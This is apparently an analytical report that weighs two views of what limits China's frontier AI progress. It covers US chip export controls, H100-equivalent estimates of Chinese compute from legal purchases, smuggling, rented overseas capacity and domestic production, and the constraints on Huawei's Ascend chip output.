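# Compute denial or compute abundance: which better predicts the pace of Chinese frontier AI?

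## What do the two views claim, and what would each predict?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips used to build and run the most capable AI systems. These export controls rest on the idea that a country short of chips will fall behind in AI. Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have nonetheless kept releasing models that trail the best American ones by months, and observers disagree about why. According to the compute denial view, the shortage of chips sets the pace of Chinese progress, and the gap would be much wider if the controls had no holes. According to the compute abundance view, the controls do not set the pace, because Chinese developers can get enough computing power from older chips, stockpiles, smuggling, machines rented abroad and domestic production. The dispute concerns frontier models, those at or near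 the highest general capability available at a given date.

### Chips and compute

Compute, or computing power, is used first for training. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, which are set during training. The computer goes through an enormous amount of text, predicts each next word, measures the error and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. One H100, the Nvidia chip that developers used most in 2023 and 2024, would need roughly 8,000 years to do that at its peak speed, so laboratories run tens of thousands of chips together. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

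A finished model needs more compute every time somebody uses it. This use is called inference, and the compute required rises with the number of users and the length of their tasks. Research also needs compute, because a laboratory tries many ideas on small models before it commits to a large run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts research, training and inference separately, but all three can draw on the same stock of chips. A laboratory that runs short may therefore turn customers away to keep a training run going, or postpone experiments so that it can continue serving users.

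A leading-edge chip needs high memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic speed, the number of operations it completes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between memory and the processor, and if it is too low, the arithmetic units sit idle. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory right beside the processor. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that arithmetic speed doubled roughly every 2.3 years and bandwidth only every 4.1. Links between chips matter too, since a frontier model is too big for one chip and the pieces must constantly exchange results. Training needs both speed and bandwidth across a great many chips at once. For inference, bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed, as Chris McGuire explains in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

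Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, uses the same unit to measure China's stock of chips.

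This measure is based on chip specifications, and it can understate or overstate how useful a chip is in practice. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, counts for less than a sixth of an H100, yet it has the memory bandwidth to serve users well. Chinese chips tend to perform worse than their specifications suggest, partly because of their software, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as bug-prone, badly documented and unstable. The choice of measure can also change the apparent trend. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running models on long, many-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

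### What the United States restricts

The controls cover finished chips, the machines that make chips, and memory. Since October 2022 the United States has barred the export to China of AI chips equal to or better than Nvidia's A100. McGuire describes limits on memory bandwidth and on total processing performance, which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The rules also keep Chinese designers from ordering advanced AI chips from foreign factories such as TSMC's in Taiwan, so they must rely on Chinese factories, mainly those of SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker. The equipment controls stop SMIC from buying the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so it makes advanced chips with older tools, with more waste and at higher cost. Since December 2024 the United States has also controlled high-bandwidth memory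 (HBM) as a separate part. The long-standing gap was remote access, the renting of chips in someone else's data centre. David Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee in June that it remained unaddressed, and a US rule on it followed in November 2026.

A handful of chips come up again and again in this debate. Huawei's Ascend line is the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's.

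| Chip | Maker | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | Released in 2020; the level at which the 2022 controls began |
| H100 | Nvidia | Hopper generation, 2022; the unit in H100e |
| H800 | Nvidia | An H100 with slower links between chips, built to comply with the first controls; DeepSeek used it for its V3 and R1 models |
| H20 | Nvidia | A cut-down H200 for China, weak in arithmetic and strong in memory bandwidth |
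| H200 | Nvidia | An H100 with more and faster memory; Washington announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales to China |
| B300 | Nvidia | Blackwell generation, the successor to Hopper; US policy keeps it from China |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | Huawei's best chip of 2025; DeepSeek's researchers put it at 60 percent of an H100 in practice |
| Ascend 950 | Huawei | The 2026 series, with lower total processing performance than the 910C on Huawei's own roadmap |

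### The case that chips set the pace

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives the fullest statement of the denial view in its policy essay *2028* (2026). Anthropic writes that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and that "it is compute constraints that limit their ability to keep up". In its account, they stay close through American chips, smuggled in or used in data centres abroad, and through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic thinks that if the United States and its allies closed both routes, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, so that China would not match an American advance of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In its other scenario, they leave the routes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind in 2028, despite weak domestic chip production.

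Anthropic also expects the effect of a compute shortage to compound. Laboratories find better algorithms by running experiments, and more compute lets them run more. This feedback loop should get faster as models take over more of the research. On this view, better algorithms cannot make up for a shortage of chips for long, because laboratories need chips to find them.

The company has a stake in the matter because it competes with cheaper Chinese models and says that Chinese rivals have distilled its own. Its argument is also hard to disprove on present evidence, since a small gap can count as proof of leaks and a large one as proof that the controls work. But its prediction that the gap will grow to a year or more if the two routes are closed could be proven wrong.

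A country's output of compute is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the performance of each, and McGuire argues that Huawei is behind on both. Even on the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei makes four million chips in 2027, he estimates that it would produce only 2 percent of Nvidia's computing power that year. He judges China equal or superior to the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity, so he attributes the whole American lead to compute. He therefore predicts that Chinese developers will grow more constrained over time, and that large sales of H200s would help them catch up.

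The Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, calculates that unrestricted H200 exports would shrink the American advantage in compute to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how many chips China wanted and how far developers move to 4-bit arithmetic, which newer chips support and the H200 does not. IFP adds that H200s for China compete with Blackwell chips for American buyers, because both need much of the same memory and factory capacity. Neither McGuire's forecast nor IFP's range establishes how many months of model progress a given number of chips is worth.

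### The case that China has enough

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended the opposite position in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged him. Their example was Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. Huang said Mythos had needed a "fairly mundane amount" of computing capacity, of a type that is abundant in China, and that the Chinese "have plenty of compute already."

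Huang argues that a chip's efficiency matters where power is scarce, as in the United States, but that where power is plentiful and data centres stand empty, a company can wire together more of the older chips. He regards chips from the 7-nanometre process, the one available to SMIC, as roughly equal to the Hopper chips on which developers trained most of today's models. He gives algorithms even more weight. By his figures, hardware gets about 25 percent better a year, whereas good computer science can improve an algorithm's performance tenfold, and half the world's AI researchers are Chinese.

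Patel pressed Huang on numbers, since spare electricity is no help without chips to plug in. When he asked how many Huawei had shipped, Huang answered "Millions". McGuire's high assumption for 2025, double the largest public estimate, was 800,000. Patel also rejected Huang's framing of compute as a threshold that China had already passed. He argued that "any marginal compute is helpful" because a laboratory with more of it trains a better model sooner and runs more copies. If Huang is right, another hundred thousand chips would hardly change the date of the next Chinese model, while on Patel's account they would bring it forward. Huang also said that America should "always have more" compute, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra compute gives no lead.

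Nvidia has a clear commercial interest in the debate. Dyos (2025), in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, reported that the company wrote down $5.5 billion of inventory after Washington began requiring licences for its China sales, and quoted Huang as saying that export control "was a failure". By October 2025, according to Ma (2025), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, Huang said the company's share of the Chinese market was zero. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* went through the layers of the AI industry and concluded that, in the West, only Nvidia and its competitor AMD gain commercially from selling AI chips to China. Like Anthropic, it also objected to Huang's trust in algorithms on the grounds that inventing them takes compute.

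Some who have no chips to sell also hold a milder version of the view. *Beyond Chips*, from the think tank American Action Forum, accepts that access to compute shapes the pace of AI progress, but takes DeepSeek's success as a sign that "technological adaptation can counteract compute limitations". It cites as a precedent the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to their Cold War adversaries. Those controls delayed the adversaries without stopping them, and the Forum advises policymakers to expect the same of chip controls on China.

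*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that Chinese developers did adapt. It studies open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and counts how often developers copied language-model code repositories on GitHub to work on them. Around major US policy events, the weekly count rose by 0.143 copies per repository for China and by 0.012 for the United States, and the gap was largest for export controls on compute. After 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards compression, more efficient fine-tuning and other ways to use fewer chips. Jin and colleagues present this as an association, and GitHub activity does not directly measure frontier capability. The result therefore suggests that shortage changed what Chinese developers worked on, but it does not establish whether the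 change made up for the missing chips.

Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, doubts that the two countries are running the same race. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry are in "several different AI races": to make models efficient, to get them adopted at home and abroad, and to build AI into robots, cars and factories. If the competition were only about compute and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, he said, the United States would have the decisive advantage. Chan attributes China's compute shortage to a lack of capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest some $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. He expects the controls to slow China in the near term but not to halt it.

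A Chinese company may train a small model because it cannot buy chips, because it cannot afford them, or because it wants a small, cheap model. Only the first reason supports the denial view, so a model's small size does not by itself show that denial has slowed Chinese AI.

### What each view predicts

Chan and the American Action Forum both grant that controls slow China somewhat, and Anthropic grants that Chinese models are close to American ones. They therefore disagree about how strongly the supply of chips affects the capability gap, which is the time since American models first reached the best Chinese model's current level. The table shows what should happen if each view is right, though few people who hold either view make predictions this precise.

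| | If compute denial is right | If compute abundance is right |
|---|---|---|
| Size and trend of the gap | It widens as China's share of compute shrinks, and passes a year if smuggling, remote access and distillation end | It stays at some months, or narrows, even while the United States pulls ahead in compute |
| Supply shocks | A cut leads to later or weaker models after a delay; a new source of chips leads to a catch-up | Laboratories switch to another source and releases keep their rhythm |
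| Ranking of laboratories | The Chinese companies with the most compute have the best models | Small laboratories with good methods match or beat richer ones |
| Where shortages appear | In large training runs and in experiments, even at companies with cash to spend | Mainly in serving users, or in budgets, while frontier training goes ahead |

The present size of the gap doesn't show which view is right. Suppose that the leading American laboratory multiplies its training compute by five each year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, and that its best Chinese rival always has a fifth as much. If we ignore improvements in methods, the rival always reaches each level exactly one year later. Chips alone set that delay, but it would also stay constant if chips hardly mattered and the follower just needed some months to study what the leader had done, reproduce it and release a model. If the rival's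 share dropped from a fifth to a twenty-fifth, the delay would grow to two years if chips set it, but would stay the same if it depended on the time needed to copy the leader.

Changes in chip supply are therefore better evidence than the size of the gap, provided the comparison allows for a lag. Companies can keep using chips they already own for years, and a large model takes months to prepare and train, so a cut in supply may take a year or more to affect the models. A good release in the quarter after a new rule shows very little about the rule's effect. Distillation also makes the results harder to interpret. If the gap holds steady through a cut, chips may never have been the constraint, or Chinese laboratories may have relied more on distilling American models in the meantime.

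Comparisons inside China remove some of this, because laboratories there face the same American rules but have very different amounts of compute. However, large companies have more staff, data and cash than start-ups, as well as more chips, so a ranking that follows compute may reflect wealth instead. It would be more informative if a start-up repeatedly beat companies with several times its compute, which would be hard to square with the denial view.

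Evidence of shortages needs the same care. Chinese executives often say that they lack chips, and Feith counts their complaints, along with the smuggling, as signs of "a policy that is biting". But a company that wants Washington to relax the rules has a reason to complain. Feith also cites an estimate that smuggling supplied about a third of China's compute through 2025. That share reflects both how badly buyers wanted the chips and how many got through. The prices buyers paid are better evidence of a shortage than the number of chips they received, since a laboratory with compute to spare has no reason to pay a smuggler's premium.

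## How much computing power can Chinese developers use, and where does it come from?

According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), restricted Nvidia servers could sell on the Chinese grey market for one and a half times to twice the manufacturer's price. That premium suggests compute was scarce, but it doesn't show how much China has. Analysts have to estimate the total from company accounts, indictments, customs records and press reports, some of which are much more reliable than others.

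The most detailed count is from April 2026, when ChinaTalk tried to add up every chip that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented. ChinaTalk estimated the total at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with 90 percent confidence that the true figure lies between 1.8 and 4.8 million.

| Source of compute | Best estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|---|
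| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 7 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

On these figures, rented machines and Chinese-made chips each supplied about a third of the total, while legal purchases and smuggling each supplied about a sixth. The last column shows roughly how reliable each number is. Only the number in the first row is nearly as reliable as an ordinary accounting figure.

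### Chips bought legally

Nvidia publicly reports its revenue from China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes estimating the number of chips sold from that revenue, and ChinaTalk builds on Epoch AI's figures. Chinese customers bought roughly 198,000 A100s before the first controls of October 2022. Over the following year they bought about 121,000 A800s (an A100 with slower links between chips) and 116,000 H800s, until Washington restricted those too. They then bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States stopped those sales in April 2025. AMD chips add little to the total. The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and ChinaTalk had to estimate China's share, whereas the A800, H800 and H20 were made only for China.

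The 1.5 million H20s amount to only 224,000 H100e because each has so little arithmetic speed. The A100s, A800s and H800s, which a laboratory would want for training, together come to about 217,000 H100e, a modest amount for a whole country. For inference, however, ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100. If an H20 serves users about as well as an H100, the H20s are equivalent to 1.5 million H100s for that purpose, which is more than half of ChinaTalk's total for all sources. Older chips therefore support the abundance view much more strongly for running models than for training them.

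The stockpile is also unevenly distributed among developers. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that DeepSeek bought many Nvidia chips before the bans and could therefore keep training inside China, while Alibaba and ByteDance moved work abroad. The chips are ageing, with the oldest A100s dating from 2020, and ChinaTalk's count does not subtract any that have burnt out.

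New legal imports have added little confirmed computing power. ChinaTalk left pending orders for Nvidia's H200 out of its April total because regulators were holding them up. In November, The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reported that Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, and that Nvidia had stopped shipping the chip to China. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so those 600,000 chips would have more than doubled the stock of legally bought foreign chips.

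### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's, at 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It is based on two separate calculations, one about chips that leave legitimate supply chains and one about chips on sale in China.

Epoch AI's database of alleged cases of chips being diverted to China totals nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Two cases account for about nine tenths of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100e. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only some 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000, mostly Blackwell chips, as 111,000 H100e.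 Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips to China, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Courts have not ruled on most of the allegations in the database.

Epoch AI then has to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Its central assumption, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The same documented cases imply eight times as much smuggling at a 10 percent detection rate as at 80 percent, and uncertainty about this rate accounts for most of the uncertainty in the estimate. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100e.

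The second calculation multiplies the number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Selling restricted chips is not a crime in China, so reporters have been able to find sellers and interview them. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and gets a median of about 700,000 H100e over the two years. The agreement between the two results is weaker support than it seems, because the top of each range is about nine or ten times the bottom.

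The published estimates are also not independent of one another. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from under 20,000 to almost 800,000. ChinaTalk used that figure as the starting point for its simulation of 2025, and Epoch AI modelled its market calculation on CNAS's. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI differ less on the number of chips, 378,000 against 466,000, than on which chips they think were smuggled, since Epoch AI assumes many more Blackwells. A single case can also change an estimate substantially, as when ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents after the Supermicro charges became public.

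As a separate check, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (September 2026) compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Large-scale smuggling through Malaysia would produce a gap like this one of over $3 billion. Adding the gap to the other figures could double-count servers, because it may include some that went missing from Megaspeed's Malaysian sites.

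Epoch AI's median matches the one-third share that Feith cited, but that is a third of the chips physically inside China. If rented capacity is included, Epoch AI's 660,000 would be a little over a fifth of the total, and ChinaTalk's own lower estimate is a sixth. Using the one-third figure to show that China depends on smugglers leaves out rented capacity, the largest foreign source.

### Capacity rented abroad

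American export controls were written for goods, so they applied when somebody shipped a restricted chip to China or sold one to a barred buyer. If a Singaporean company buys Nvidia chips, puts them in a Malaysian data centre and lets a Chinese company use them over a network, the chips never enter China and the Chinese company never owns them. It sends in data and code and gets back a trained model. Epoch AI describes such use as generally permitted, subject to end-use checks and sanctions screening. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, likewise stressed that the arrangements were neither secret nor illicit.

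The US government had chances to change this. The AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into risk tiers for chip exports, never took effect. The Trump administration withdrew it as too broad and too hard to enforce, according to Asia Times. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department authority over cloud access, but the bill was still pending in the Senate in mid-November. Most of the gap stayed open until that month's rule closed it.

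*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) points out that licences reportedly capped each Chinese customer at 75,000 H200s and that Blackwells could not be bought at all, but there was no cap on how many Blackwells the same customer could rent. Tencent, for example, agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, which have the computing power of perhaps 37,000 H100s. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese customers have also reserved capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years.

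Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing power Chinese developers rent in total. To estimate an upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025, then subtracted what went to China, what went to companies that don't rent out chips, and what American frontier laboratories use. That left about 9 million that somebody could in principle rent. Her lower bound, the sum of deals that journalists have confirmed, is 670,000, and she thinks the truth is probably near it. ChinaTalk's April estimate of just over a million came from a simulation that assigned a range of possible sizes to each known project, added a multiplier for undiscovered projects, and drew values at random many thousands of times. The largest single unknown was a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

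IFP also estimated about a million H100e, for the end of 2026. Before the November rule, it projected that the figure would nearly triple to 2.8 million a year later. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published after the rule, gives roughly 1.2 million. These estimates are not fully independent, because King and ChinaTalk both worked largely from press reports and public documents about the same projects. They also fit poorly with what has been built since. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100e of new capacity between January and October 2026 in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, at sites whose tenants are probably Chinese. If the rented pool was already near a million in the spring, it should have grown well past that by the autumn. Either the earlier figures were too high, the newer ones are too low, or some of the new capacity serves non-Chinese customers.

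Estimates of the rented share range from about a fifth to more than a third, partly because they use different denominators. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told The Straits Times that rented chips make up roughly 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, but the newspaper printed no range or method. ChinaTalk estimated more than a third in April and, with a new model, about a fifth in November. IFP's figures imply 22 percent for 2026 and 32 percent for 2027. ChinaTalk gets a fifth when it counts all Chinese compute, but a third when it counts only what could train the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

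The delay in sending signals to distant data centres almost certainly does not keep Chinese companies from using rented capacity for large training runs, although ChinaTalk had said in April that it probably would. Training needs fast links between the chips in a cluster, but not between the cluster and Beijing. Asia Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that four Chinese engineers flew to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data. The Financial Times, as summarised by Techzine, found that training abroad had risen steadily after the April 2025 restrictions on the H20. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, has since analysed six leading models from four Chinese laboratories and concluded that they show signs that Blackwell chips were used, which the laboratories could only have rented or smuggled.

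Some companies depended on this capacity much more than others. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said that Moonshot and Alibaba relied on it more heavily than other developers, who train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware. ByteDance had probably taken the largest share. DayOne, which operates the two largest Johor sites, earns 69 percent of its revenue from one customer with a short-video platform, and ChinaTalk believes that customer is ByteDance.

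### How far the totals agree

By autumn 2026, estimates were well above ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. IFP put China's total at 4.6 million H100e and expected 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 percent of it on American-designed chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian-language account of the study. ChinaTalk's November figures imply a total nearer 6 million, if 1.2 million rented H100e make up a fifth of it. Some of the increase is real growth and some comes from a change of method, so the estimates don't show that capacity doubled in seven months.

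By the Chinese government's count, China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian report from a conference in Hunan. An exaflop here is a billion billion operations per second, but how much computing power that represents depends on the number format. An earlier official figure, 788 exaflops in June 2025, referred to 16-bit operations, according to Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025). An H100 performs about a thousandth of an exaflop in that format, so if the 2026 figure also counts 16-bit operations, the official total is about 2.6 million H100e.

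The official count is a useful cross-check because it doesn't rely on American guesses about smuggling. Without rented capacity, IFP's total would be 3.6 million, a million more than the official one. Companies with smuggled chips have little reason to declare them, which could explain part of the difference. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Chinese capacity, on the official count, also grew about 2.5-fold. The comparison is loose, because the first figure measures new sales and the second measures total capacity, but it gives no sign of the collapse in China's share of the world's compute that a strict version of the denial view would predict.

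ChinaTalk also estimated China's computing power from what Chinese models need. It estimated the chips required to serve all their users, assuming that those chips are busy 55 percent of the time, and added about 128,000 H100e for training, for a total of 558,000. To allow for chips in reserve, in transit, between runs or not yet switched on, it then assumed that the whole Chinese fleet does useful work at only 20 percent of capacity, which raised the estimate to 2.8 million. ChinaTalk found the match with its other count impressive, but the result depends heavily on the 20 percent assumption. The same calculation gives 1.9 million at 30 percent and 5.6 million at 10 percent.

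If 558,000 H100e are enough for all the visible work of Chinese laboratories, and the country has five times that, then either a large reserve is available or much of the fleet is unsuitable for that work. Jensen Huang's case for abundance depends on the reserve being available.

### American holdings and the largest clusters

Google alone holds about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That is more than IFP's total for everything Chinese developers can use. The five largest American cloud companies together own over 70 percent of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026. That is about equal to most of China's national stock, based on the Chinese government's figure.

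The rented chips count on both sides of the comparison, though, because one country's companies own them and another's use them. Oracle, for example, owns machines in Johor that a Chinese company uses. The American figures are also inexact. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) recorded a correction for Oracle chips that the institute had failed to subtract from its category for other owners. The mistake had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, as much as most estimates of all the computing power that Chinese companies rent.

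Published estimates of the American advantage in computing power range from nearly five times to almost fifty, depending on what the analyst counts. Tao cites Epoch AI's figures for installed compute, which give the United States about 70 percent and China 15 percent, a ratio of nearly five. She also cites the research organisation RAND's view that the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. IFP puts the advantage in training compute at about sixteen times. For chips made in 2026 alone, assuming China gets none of them through exports or smuggling, IFP calculates an advantage of 21 to 49 times. These figures are compatible, because the gap is smallest when the count includes all installed chips, old and new, and much larger when it covers only new or concentrated hardware.

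Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* quotes an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. ChinaTalk notes that the 1.2 million H100e of rented capacity shared by all Chinese companies is roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. American capacity is also growing quickly. OpenAI's capacity, measured by electrical power, grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Before the rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis had expected all overseas leasing by the big Chinese cloud companies to reach nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029.

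Inside China, Huawei has installed many of its newest chips at one of the country's largest data centres, in Horinger County, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI calculates that the site has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the United States, according to the Hindustan Times article *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Matching Colossus 2 would take about fourteen such sites, and they would be a poor substitute for a single data centre in a large training run. Chinese companies have also built several large clusters at home with smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, but industry insiders in the same article say these are far from enough to meet demand.

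The largest machines available to Chinese developers were therefore probably outside China. Three data centres in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Oracle had planned to lease Tencent 100,000 chips for five years, but cancelled in early November 2026 after American officials objected. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but the US government returned the applications without a decision. The purchases would have roughly doubled China's capacity abroad.

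### Why installed compute overstates usable compute

On paper, China's 2.8 million H100e have been ample for training any model yet released. At peak speed, they could do all the arithmetic of Grok 4's training in about 25 hours. But no company can use the whole stock as one machine, because it is spread across hundreds of owners and hundreds of buildings, and consists of a dozen kinds of chip that need different software. People who argue that China has abundant compute often overlook these limits.

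The Chinese government counts 52 computing centres with over 10,000 AI chips each, but their capacity depends on the type of chip. Ten thousand H20s are equivalent to 1,500 H100s and would need more than five years at peak speed for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Ten thousand of Huawei's 910Cs are equivalent to about 7,700 H100s by ChinaTalk's conversion and would need just over a year, if they ran at speeds that Chinese chips rarely reach in practice. Mixing chip types in one cluster provides less usable computing power than their combined total, because all the chips must finish each step before any can begin the next, and the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones.

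Many data centres were also built far from the cities where AI companies work. Local governments, state telecoms companies and private investors put large sums into data centres after 2022, and The Star's *Tech war* (2024) reported that more than 250 were complete or under construction by June 2024. Demand was weak, and the chips were often a poor match for what customers wanted. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, published by Introl, a company that installs data-centre hardware, repeats Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of new capacity stood unused in some facilities. It also reports that the monthly rent of a server with H100s fell from 180,000 yuan to 75,000.

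Falling rents count against the denial view, because H100s should not be cheap to rent in a country desperate for chips. One possible reason, based on Introl's account, is that after DeepSeek released its models, many small companies stopped training their own and adapted DeepSeek's instead, so demand for small numbers of rented servers disappeared. Many of the new centres had been designed for training and responded too slowly to serve users well. Frontier laboratories still wanted large clusters of new chips, which the glut did not supply. The 80 percent figure describes the worst sites, not the national average, for which nobody has given a reliable number.

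Companies' later behaviour is better evidence. In November 2026, with the new rule approaching, a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to secure Nvidia capacity overseas, and smaller laboratories were approaching landlords in Southeast Asia, according to people who spoke to Reuters for a story in Khaleej Times. They probably would not have looked abroad if idle data centres at home could have done the work. Some of the least-used data centres in China already have chips, which also weakens Huang's argument that the country can fill its empty ones with more of the older chips.

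Inference takes a large part of what remains. ChinaTalk estimates that serving users accounts for about 430,000 of the 558,000 H100e that Chinese models need, or more than three quarters. Liu Wenqiang, deputy head of a Chinese government research centre for the information industry, expects inference to make up 85 percent of the country's AI computing capacity by 2030.

ChinaTalk's November model tries to estimate how much of China's computing power could train advanced models by counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. By that count, China has about 3.6 million H100 equivalents, a third of them rented. The estimate is still generous, because a cluster of just over 2,000 H20s would count even though its arithmetic speed is only that of about 300 H100s.

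## How far can Chinese-made chips replace imported ones?

Chinese-made chips supplied about a third of ChinaTalk's April total, and they matter more each time Washington closes off another way to buy or rent Nvidia chips. Epoch AI assumes Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power Chinese chip companies produce, so how far China can do without imports depends largely on Huawei's Ascend line.

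### From wafer to finished chip

Each Huawei Ascend chip contains one or two processor dies, rectangles of silicon that a factory prints on a wafer and then cuts apart. A memory maker stacks layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant then mounts the dies and HBM stacks on a common base with dense wiring between them. The scarcest of these parts limits how many chips Huawei can finish, and the scarcest part has changed over time.

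In 2024, the supply of dies limited Huawei's production of Ascend chips. SMIC was struggling to ramp up production, and each 910C needs two very large dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Huawei made up the difference with dies from TSMC, which it was not allowed to buy. Epoch AI reports that Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of wafers through another company, Sophgo. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis study, counts more than 2.9 million dies in this "die bank". It estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and that it would have shipped far fewer in both years without the die bank.

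SMIC then caught up. Patel and colleagues put its capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They calculated that a single-digit percentage of that capacity could produce more than a million Ascend dies. They also estimated that SMIC could have made enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million older 910Bs. Huawei finished far fewer chips because it didn't have enough memory for them.

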